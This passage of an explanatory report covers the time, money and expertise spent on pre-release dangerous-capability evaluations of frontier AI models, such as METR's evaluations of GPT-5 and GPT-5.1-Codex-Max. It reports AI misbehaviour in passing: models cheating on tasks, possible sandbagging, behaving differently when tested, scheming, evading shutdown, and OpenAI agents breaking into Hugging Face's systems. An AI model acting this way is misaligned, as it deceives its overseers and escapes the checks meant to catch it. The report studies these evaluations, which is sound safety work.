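# Cost, time and expertise in dangerous-capability evaluations before a model's release

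## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what they use up

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause severe harm. The harms are biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and dangerous action by a model on its own. Developers and outside bodies apply these evaluations mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards it would need.

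Developers publish safety frameworks that tie evaluation results to release decisions. The frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would require strong safeguards before a model is released. A common example is the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, most companies keep the testing team separate from the team that builds the model. Typically, a named decision-maker has the authority to stop a release or further training.

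OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 followed this pattern. On 7 August, the company said that after internal evaluations it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and slowed development. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating based on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. By then it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the results and judged the safeguards itself, which is the usual arrangement and the main argument for outside evaluators.

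*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind such tests, describes their reasoning in five steps. The evaluator works out how a future system could cause harm, picks precursor capabilities that would appear before the dangerous ones, designs proxy tasks for those precursors, and tries to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until it has sufficient precautions in place. This reasoning assumes that the precursors appear long enough before the dangerous capabilities for somebody to notice, and a slow evaluation uses up some of that time.

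### Who runs them, and where the release window falls

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies do much of the testing internally. External evaluators also contribute. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical virology knowledge.

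OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides external testing into independent evaluations using the evaluators' own methods, reviews of the developer's methods, and probing by subject experts. For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI chose a review of its own methods. The tests involved retraining the model on a large scale for harmful ends, and few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat that. External evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI approves what they publish about unreleased models. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free model use, which never depends on the result, and some decline.

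Governments have their own institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in 2026. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. US government testing is also voluntary for companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled a framework for voluntary cyber tests in August.

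The release window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a near-final model and the model's release. It opens late because developers first train a model on a large body of text and only then fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark run before fine-tuning may give little information about the finished product. External evaluators often get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have reasons to keep the window short, because outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets and staff have to supervise them.

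Even with ample time, testing a model just before release has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version comes too late to prevent harm that arises while the company is already using the model internally. Such a test also doesn't examine the procedures around the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research wants to do the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing holds regardless.

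### Three designs, and expert red teaming

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short tasks that software runs and scores. A harmless example would be a hundred multiple-choice questions on why a routine laboratory procedure failed. A real example is DualChem, which Scale AI built with US CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Scale has run roughly 30 models on them, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

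In an agentic suite, the model uses tools in a computer environment to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, the evaluator might give it a command line and a small program with a bug, then use software to check whether the repaired program works. METR's public collection for autonomous capabilities consists of tasks, software for running them, and guidelines for accurate measurement. Many suites also need a human baseline, which is how long skilled people take on the same tasks or how well they score, because a model's success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are.

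An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task. For example, 40 beginners might each have to grow a yeast culture and measure its growth, 20 with the model and 20 with ordinary internet search. If 12 succeed in the first group and 8 in the second, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap that large in groups of this size.

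In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. A microbiologist might spend an afternoon asking it to plan a routine experiment and note where its advice would have helped a beginner and where it would have misled one. OpenAI reserves the term "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards and calls the rest "subject-matter expert probing". For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, its experts tried biological scenarios they had devised themselves and scored how useful the guidance would be to a novice and to someone with their own expertise. Because expert probing has no control group, it produces an informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement of it.

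The right evaluation design depends on the question the evaluator needs to answer. The Frontier Model Forum starts with relative assessments, which test whether a new model is stronger than one already judged safe. Benchmarks are often enough for these. Bottleneck assessments test whether the model removes a specific obstacle that stops attackers, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. They combine benchmarks with red teaming and sometimes trials. In threat simulations, evaluators act out a substantial part of an attack with safe substitutes. The Forum considers these so demanding that developers may do better to run them periodically than for every model.

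### Expert hours, compute and calendar time

Every evaluation design uses expert hours, compute and calendar time. Expert hours are the working time of the people who write tasks, tune the model's tools, supervise participants and read results. Compute is the processing a model needs to produce its output. External evaluators are usually billed for model use or given credits by the developer. Calendar time is the number of days from the start of the evaluation to its result.

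Evaluators with more money can fairly easily buy more compute and run tasks in parallel. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that each take the model eight hours. One copy of the model doing them in turn would need 800 hours, more than a month. A hundred copies running at once would finish in eight hours and use the same amount of compute. This may not work if the developer caps requests to the model. In its guidelines for testing autonomous models, METR (2024) includes the case of an agent that fails a time-sensitive task only because it stalls while waiting for a busy model.

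Expert work is harder to divide among people. If 300 runs fail and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes 100 hours. Five readers could finish in 20 hours each, but only if all five can recognise the mistakes and the developer has cleared them to see the runs. Doubling the budget for an eight-week laboratory study pays for a second laboratory and more participants, but the study still takes eight weeks.

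Compute does not reliably replace experts either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated, with six days on site in total. This was an incident inquiry, not a pre-release test, but they faced the same shortage of expert time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

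OpenAI has since allowed more time. In November 2026 it announced a first round of evaluators working inside the company, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo's share as six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Twenty-four people working for one month would put in the same hours but see only a quarter of the period. Evaluators can learn less in the same hours if their access is limited, however, and Mother Jones (whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research and selects which employees Apollo's team can speak to.

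Access can also save time. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. An evaluator who can see them gets a less noisy estimate from each question and so needs fewer repeated runs.

### Fixed cost and cost per model

Some of the expense comes once and some returns with every model. Let F be the cost of building an evaluation, N the number of models tested before it loses its use, and m the cost of running it on one more model. The average cost per model is then

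C = F/N + m

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark costs $200,000 to write and check and $2,000 to run on each model. Over 20 models, the cost per model, C, is $10,000 + $2,000 = $12,000. If the benchmark is useless after four models, C rises to $52,000. A panel of specialists costs $20,000 to recruit and brief, plus $20,000 in fees per model. Its cost per model is $25,000 over four models, about half that of the benchmark, and $21,000 over 20. The two cost the same when 200,000/N + 2,000 = 20,000/N + 20,000, which gives N = 10 models. This compares only their prices. A panel's opinion and a benchmark score are also different kinds of evidence.

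| Design | Building it once (F) | One more model (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Experts write and check questions | Compute and a little staff time |
| Agentic suite | Engineers and specialists build tasks, environments and scoring; skilled people supply the human baseline | Compute, tuning of the model's tools, reading of failed runs |
| Uplift trial | Researchers write the protocol and the scoring rules | Participants, supervisors and the weeks the task takes |
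| Expert red teaming | Organisers recruit and brief specialists | The specialists' hours |

A planner can estimate F and m beforehand, but N is largely a guess. Models may saturate the test, scoring so high that it no longer separates them or rules out a risk, or the questions may leak into training data. Both problems threatened ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. Because of doubts about leakage, OpenAI built a further set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, incurring part of F again. Scale AI keeps DualChem's questions private to delay leakage.

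An external evaluator can raise N by testing for several companies, and Apollo Research gives this as a reason to pool expertise on scheming in outside organizations. Pooling works only if several developers give these organizations access. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

The formula holds for money and expert hours but is misleading for calendar time. A suite that takes six months to build and is used to test six models does not add a month to each release window, because it can be finished before the first window opens. Only the days counted in m have to fit within each window.

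### What takes time inside the window

A good part of that time goes to elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Models often fail tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget (the maximum amount of text it may read and write in one attempt) unused. METR calls these failures spurious and asks evaluators to fix them or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure, and evaluators can count it as one if good-faith attempts to fix it on practice tasks have not worked. Some failures fall in between, such as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, and fixing this may hurt its performance on other tasks.

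Under METR's guidelines, evaluators run the model on a practice set, read the failures, fix the most important causes and run it again. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep turning up. Then they run the real test set, read every run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests.

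Much of this work concerns the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. At a minimum, METR's scaffold requirements are that the model can reason step by step, use a command line and see its output, and have some way to handle tasks too long for its context window. An evaluator with several scaffolds should either try them all and keep the best or justify a selection. Each scaffold tried requires another set of runs.

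Evaluators can start earlier if the developer gives them a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints to outsiders since GPT-4. But training continues after that, so the released model may differ from the one they tested. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the final model and then use automated measurements to confirm that little has changed since, but the Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. A careful evaluator therefore keeps some days free to repeat key tests on the final version.

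Evaluators also have to deal with refusals. When a model refuses to answer, they cannot tell whether it could have answered, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore produce "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI defines as models that answer any request, even a harmful one. Only the developer can make such a version of an unreleased closed model. Making it takes additional training, and sharing it with outsiders requires strict security. If an evaluator receives it on the fifth day of a ten-day testing window, five days remain for all the tests that depend on it.

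## How many days outside evaluators get before release, and what they run in them

Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI usually get between a few working days and three weeks to test a model with their own methods before release, in cases with published figures. A ten-day window is therefore not short by current standards.

### The disclosed windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026. The blogger used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original sources for verified information. That advice is sound. For example, the post credits a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al.", but the same words appear in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

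In the table below, METR's report confirms the entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Charnock and colleagues took the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its system card. The other rows rely on the post's quotations from system cards and METR reports, so any exact figure needed for planning is best checked in those documents. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and OpenAI develops the others.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed window | Weekdays |
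|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (6 days) | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
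| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
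| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (8 days) | 6 |

The weekday counts include the first and last day and ignore public holidays. Where a source gives only a number of weeks, each week counts as five days. The sources don't all count days the same way. The six days given for o1-preview exclude either the first or the last day of the period, while the eight days given for GPT-5.5 include both. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days, but neither quotation makes this clear.

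The post lists only models with a stated or roughly inferable duration. Many others had outside tests of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter. For the months after April 2026, there are testers' accounts but no dates. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't name these testers or give figures for particular models. The table can't show whether they are right about a general decline, because METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks and then fell to two, and the three-day window involved a different evaluator and a different developer.

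Some earlier periods of expert red teaming look much longer than those in the table, but the figures aren't comparable. According to miclchen, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Red teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, and Google's outside testers had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The GPT-4 figure counts from the start of recruitment, and the GPT-4o figure covers the whole programme, in which any single tester may have had access for only a few days.

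### Three to eight days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. UK AISI had three working days with it. Apollo Research, which tests for scheming, received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January, ten days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than these dates suggest.

Apollo then decided not to give any formal assessment of the model because the experiments it had in mind would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the post.

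Even an evaluator that already has a set of scheming tests may not be able to get a meaningful result in a week, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception could have reflected awareness of the evaluation. If Opus 4.6 posed the same problem, a quick run of the existing tests would have produced a reassuring score that nobody could interpret, and Apollo would have needed new experiments to resolve the problem. This explanation is an inference, since the quoted sentence mentions only time. The decision left anyone judging the release without a formal finding on scheming from Apollo, but it also kept Anthropic from presenting a hurried test as a pass.

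Other evaluators completed work in windows of similar length. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and tested its autonomous capabilities and its skill at AI research. METR had received the smaller o1-mini six days earlier, which may have let it do some of the set-up in advance. SecureBio ran its own biology and biosecurity evaluations on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. US CAISI did at least two or three days of red teaming on Claude Opus 4.5 in a one-week window.

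All three used methods they could apply immediately. METR and SecureBio brought their own evaluations, and specialists can start probing a model on the day they get access. Apollo lacked a test suited to the model and didn't expect to develop one quickly.

Short notice makes such preparation harder. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch. According to miclchen, Anthropic called this "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week.

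### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published an unusually detailed account of the two weeks it spent evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR wanted to know whether this model, or one that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and whether it could acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people and evade shutdown.

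The main test was METR's agentic suite, in this case 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. METR has estimates of how long people need for each task, and it used these with the model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, the previous model METR had assessed this way, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

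METR spent much of its remaining effort checking whether its time-horizon estimate was too low. It tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, and both seemed to do worse than its usual one. Recalculating without seven tasks that looked faulty raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating. Staff read those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14, which they counted as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. None of these changes was large enough to alter METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

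METR also looked for deliberate underperformance in 81 runs where it could see the model's written reasoning. A monitor went through 51 of them and flagged seven, all of which proved to be false alarms when read. Staff read the other 30. METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, and scored the results by hand. The model made two attempts at each project and an early checkpoint made three. Every attempt failed, though one got notably further than GPT-5 had.

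METR did not complete several of these checks. For infrastructure reasons, it could not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as the main test. It read reasoning from a limited sample and hopes to do so across all its main runs in future. It has very few tasks longer than 20 hours, and building more is work for the months between evaluations.

The evaluation also excluded misuse, which covers help with biological or chemical weapons, and the model's alignment from the start. It left out lab sabotage too, meaning a model covertly interfering with work at an AI company, although METR had covered this for GPT-5. METR said that it had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer, but it didn't cite the two-week limit.

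METR used a checklist of questions to ask OpenAI about things METR could not test itself. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. A checklist takes an evaluator very few hours, which makes it attractive when time is short, but the answers come from the company being assessed.

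### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a few months earlier is the longest in the table. miclchen dates METR's first checkpoint to 10 July 2025, its preliminary results to 1 August and the model's release to 7 August. METR says its work took three weeks.

METR kept largely the same design. It measured the time horizon, read failed runs and gave the model the same two long projects, which it failed. METR also added methods to check whether the measurements could be trusted. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI monitor reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The monitor also detected many cases of cheating. METR used its assurance checklist for the first time in this evaluation.

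By November, therefore, METR had a monitor, a checklist and a set of results for a similar model. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relies heavily on that earlier work, because its main claim is that the new model was a small step beyond one METR had already judged unlikely to pose these risks. Two weeks were enough for this kind of comparison, but might not have been for a model with no close predecessor or one that scored far above the trend.

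According to OpenAI, other outside groups assessed GPT-5 for scheming, for deception and attempts to evade oversight, for its ability to help plan laboratory work, and for offensive cyber skills. The groups working on biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks on the model with more than 70 experts, though miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not independent. Because outside groups can work side by side, adding more of them doesn't require a longer window, but the developer has to support them all at once.

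### How the usable time shrinks

METR's published timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that the time available to test a final checkpoint can be much shorter than the nominal evaluation window. METR received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November. The next day it got access to a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. METR did not learn until 11 November that the 7 November checkpoint was to be considered final. On 12 November METR was warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations.

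METR's published results date from after this warning, except those it says are from an early checkpoint. Six of the ten weekdays in a two-week window had passed when the warning came. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report two days after the warning, on Friday 14 November.

The first six days were still of some use, because METR read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found the faulty tasks among them. Three of the five attempts at each long project also came from an early checkpoint. METR could apply what it learned about its own tasks to the later version, but it needed new runs for the scores. An evaluator who expects checkpoints to change can use the first one to find broken tasks and software problems, and leave the runs meant for publication until the model is stable. That works only if the compute and access limits allow a full set of runs in the last few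 days.

Set-up also takes some of the evaluators' time. The interface METR used to reach the model lacked an option that METR's scaffold normally uses, so the scaffold consumed more text per action and METR had to raise its token budget. Testers told Axios that they often share one access point with other testing groups and soon hit its usage caps, which leaves some days in the testing window unused.

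The terms of access can also limit which tests an evaluator is willing to run. METR's access to the version with visible reasoning did not include "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store what testers send or receive. Without it, an evaluator who wants to keep test questions out of the developer's records has reason to hold back private tasks. This may be why METR read the reasoning from only a small selection of runs, though METR does not say so.

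After testing ends, the developer needs time to read the findings before it decides whether to release the model. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its release. It delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and UK AISI finished testing Claude Opus 4.5 about four days before release. If an evaluator reported a serious problem at that stage, the developer would have less than a week to confirm it and either fix it or postpone the release.

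Evaluators also have to allow time for OpenAI to review their text, because its contracts require its written approval before they publish. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would look only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. An evaluator who wants to publish on release day has to finish a draft early enough for this review, and the time spent writing it leaves fewer days for testing.

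### The norm of 20 business days

The usual yardstick for these evaluation periods is the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues describe this in places as a minimum requirement, which is stronger than the code's wording. A developer could argue for less time for a routine test, or an evaluator for more time for a new one.

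The provision applies to a company's own evaluation teams and, through a further clause, to independent ones. The first of two exceptions to the duty to use independent evaluators is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already found acceptable. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no change in its capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A minor update might qualify, but a new flagship model that beats its predecessor on cyber or biology tests would have difficulty doing so.

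The second exception is for companies that search early and still find no qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, uses the same number more cautiously. In the wording miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". The code justifies a long window partly by the novelty of the method, while AEF-1 justifies it by the novelty of the system. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fall short of the code's example but are easier to defend under AEF-1, because METR was assessing a modest improvement on a model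 it knew.

None of the windows in the table reaches the code's figure of 20 business days of work. GPT-5 comes closest. METR got access 20 weekdays before the release day and worked on the evaluation for about 15 of them. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Five of the table's 13 rows predate the code, and a short window in the later rows doesn't prove a breach, because the code ties the length to the risk and the method. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The ten weeks of red teaming before GPT-4o's launch might be an exception, depending on how long individual testers had access.

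### What longer windows buy and what they cost

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They prompt the model in standard ways, red-team it by hand and run public benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of its capabilities, but they usually cannot design new methods or build scaffolds suited to the model. With 20 business days or more, they can create tests for the specific system, debug them, and repeat runs often enough to get statistically stable results.

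METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a partial exception to this division. In two weeks, METR could do far more than standard prompting, and repeat its evaluations after the bug warning, because it had spent years building and using its evaluation suite. Charnock and colleagues' account applies to evaluators who have to create or adapt a test during the access period, as Apollo would have had to do for Claude Opus 4.6.

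Their argument also assumes that an evaluator assigns the same number of people however long the window is, so more days mean more expert hours. Some of the benefit they describe would then come from the added hours, which extra staff could supply in a short window. But extra staff could not make the developer deliver the final checkpoint sooner, or find out on the first day which tests the model would recognise.

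Developers have three main reasons for keeping access windows short, and Charnock and colleagues take them seriously. Staff have to supervise outside access for as long as it lasts, and the people who know how to do this safely may have no time to spare. A longer evaluation may also delay the release. Finally, the model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one released.

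Companies can partly address the objection about staff time by appointing one person to coordinate with evaluators and by adopting common standards, which reduce the time both sides spend negotiating terms. Delay still hurts a developer that has competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the public, which helps explain why voluntary windows stay short.

The point about changing models is harder to dismiss, because the model METR was testing changed several times within eight days. But short windows have the same problem unless they begin after the final checkpoint is ready, and a longer window leaves more days to repeat key tests on the final version.

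Charnock and colleagues suggest that richer information or deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation window, but that evaluators also need time to use the additional access. A team with three working days can make little use of a hundred pages of internal test results. Their conclusions about short and long windows draw on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. None of the disclosed cases includes a direct test, which would give equally capable teams the same checkpoint for either one week or four and compare what they found.

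### Whether the shortage of days is the cause

In these cases, evaluators mostly ran tests they already had. METR relied on its agentic suite, SecureBio on its biology evaluations and US CAISI partly on red teaming. Evaluators spent additional time reading runs, trying other scaffolds and checking whether scores were misleading. Apollo did not run new experiments, which it would have had to develop from scratch. None of these accounts mentions an uplift trial.

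Evaluators' choice of tests depends partly on their specialities, not only on how many days they get. METR used an agentic suite when it had three weeks and would probably do the same with ten. SecureBio tests biology because that is its field. OpenAI also spreads subjects across several organisations, so a design missing from one group's report is weak evidence of what that group would have done with more days.

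Access and resources limit outside evaluations separately from time. The outside review of OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss lasted several weeks, and OpenAI cited a lack of infrastructure and expertise, rather than time, as its reason for not having outsiders repeat the tests. METR likewise attributed its incomplete comparison of scaffolds to infrastructure, and said it omitted lab sabotage because testing it would have needed closer collaboration. Guidance from the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, as summarised by UK AISI, lists four scarce resources: time, compute, access and expertise.

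These shortages may have a common cause. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. If he is right, developers that grant few days will often be restrictive in other ways too, and comparing short evaluations with long ones would exaggerate the effect of the number of days. Chan's experience as an evaluator may shape his view, but OpenAI's contract terms support his account that companies hold the power.

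Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, questions the focus on the release date. In a post that Axios quotes, he argues that a capable, misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. Giving evaluators more days before release would not help with such harm, though it would still help with misuse by the public.

Time clearly limited evaluators in two cases. METR had to collect its main results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max late in the window because the final checkpoint and the bug warning came late. Apollo cited development time as its reason for giving no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It did not say how much time it would have needed, so even 20 business days might not have been enough.

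## The cost of writing and running automated benchmarks

Almost all the cost of an automated benchmark comes before the release window opens, when experts write and check the questions and other specialists take the test. Inside the window, software can run a few hundred questions on a model within hours, probably for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. This makes benchmarks the easiest design to fit into three working days, and developers rely on them heavily. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

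Two biology benchmarks have published prices. In a post about lessons from a biology trial, METR (2026) gives prices of $0.4 million (estimated) for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse. The post doesn't break down either figure. Its author helped run the trial and cites the prices to argue that such trials cost little more than benchmarks, so both figures are best treated as rough.

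### Writing and checking questions before the window

Each VCT question describes a virology experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisers recruited question writers by email and by talking to dozens of virologists at a conference. Writers needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and had almost six years on average. The 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts edited and reviewed each one in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with a web search, and SecureBio dropped any that they answered correctly. That left 322 questions, 101 of them without an image.

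Spending $0.4 million on 322 finished questions works out to about $1,240 each. If all the money had paid for expert time at an assumed $100 an hour, it would have bought 4,000 hours, or about 12 hours per finished question. That figure includes time experts spent on the third or more of the questions that SecureBio rejected.

Checking questions is expensive even when the material is easier. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a general test whose questions have several correct options, used three annotators earning at least $35 an hour to check 1,650 questions. At least two annotators judged each question, and the team then discarded 93. If each judgement took six minutes, the checking would take at least 330 hours and cost at least $11,550. Virologists would charge more and probably need longer for each question.

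Benchmark builders can lower the cost per question with templates. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, has 1,912 tasks. People who held or were working towards a PhD wrote most of the questions about scientific literature, and each of these questions went through several rounds of review. For 400 questions on biological sequences, staff biologists instead wrote 20 templates, and the team expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences or data. This saves a lot of writing, but a model that fails one variant will often fail the other 19, so the 400 questions provide less information than 400 unrelated ones would.

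For the protocol questions in the original LAB-Bench, experts plant an error in a laboratory protocol and ask the model to find it. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench, although it cost about a seventh as much. Much of the difference arises because FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure how useful a model is in research.

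### The human baseline

Once the questions are final, specialists take the test. SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from areas in which they said they had expertise, and the virologists scored 22.1% on average. Giving every virologist all 322 questions would have taken far more hours and tested people outside their fields.

This saving makes the comparison with models less direct. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, which no single virologist took. SecureBio so also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given, and o3 outscored 94% of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that baselines shortened to save money may be less comparable with model results. It asks evaluators to disclose differences such as grading people only on questions that match their expertise.

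An evaluator who doesn't collect a human baseline before the testing window opens has to find specialists at short notice, and has nothing to compare the model's score with until they finish.

### One run on a current model

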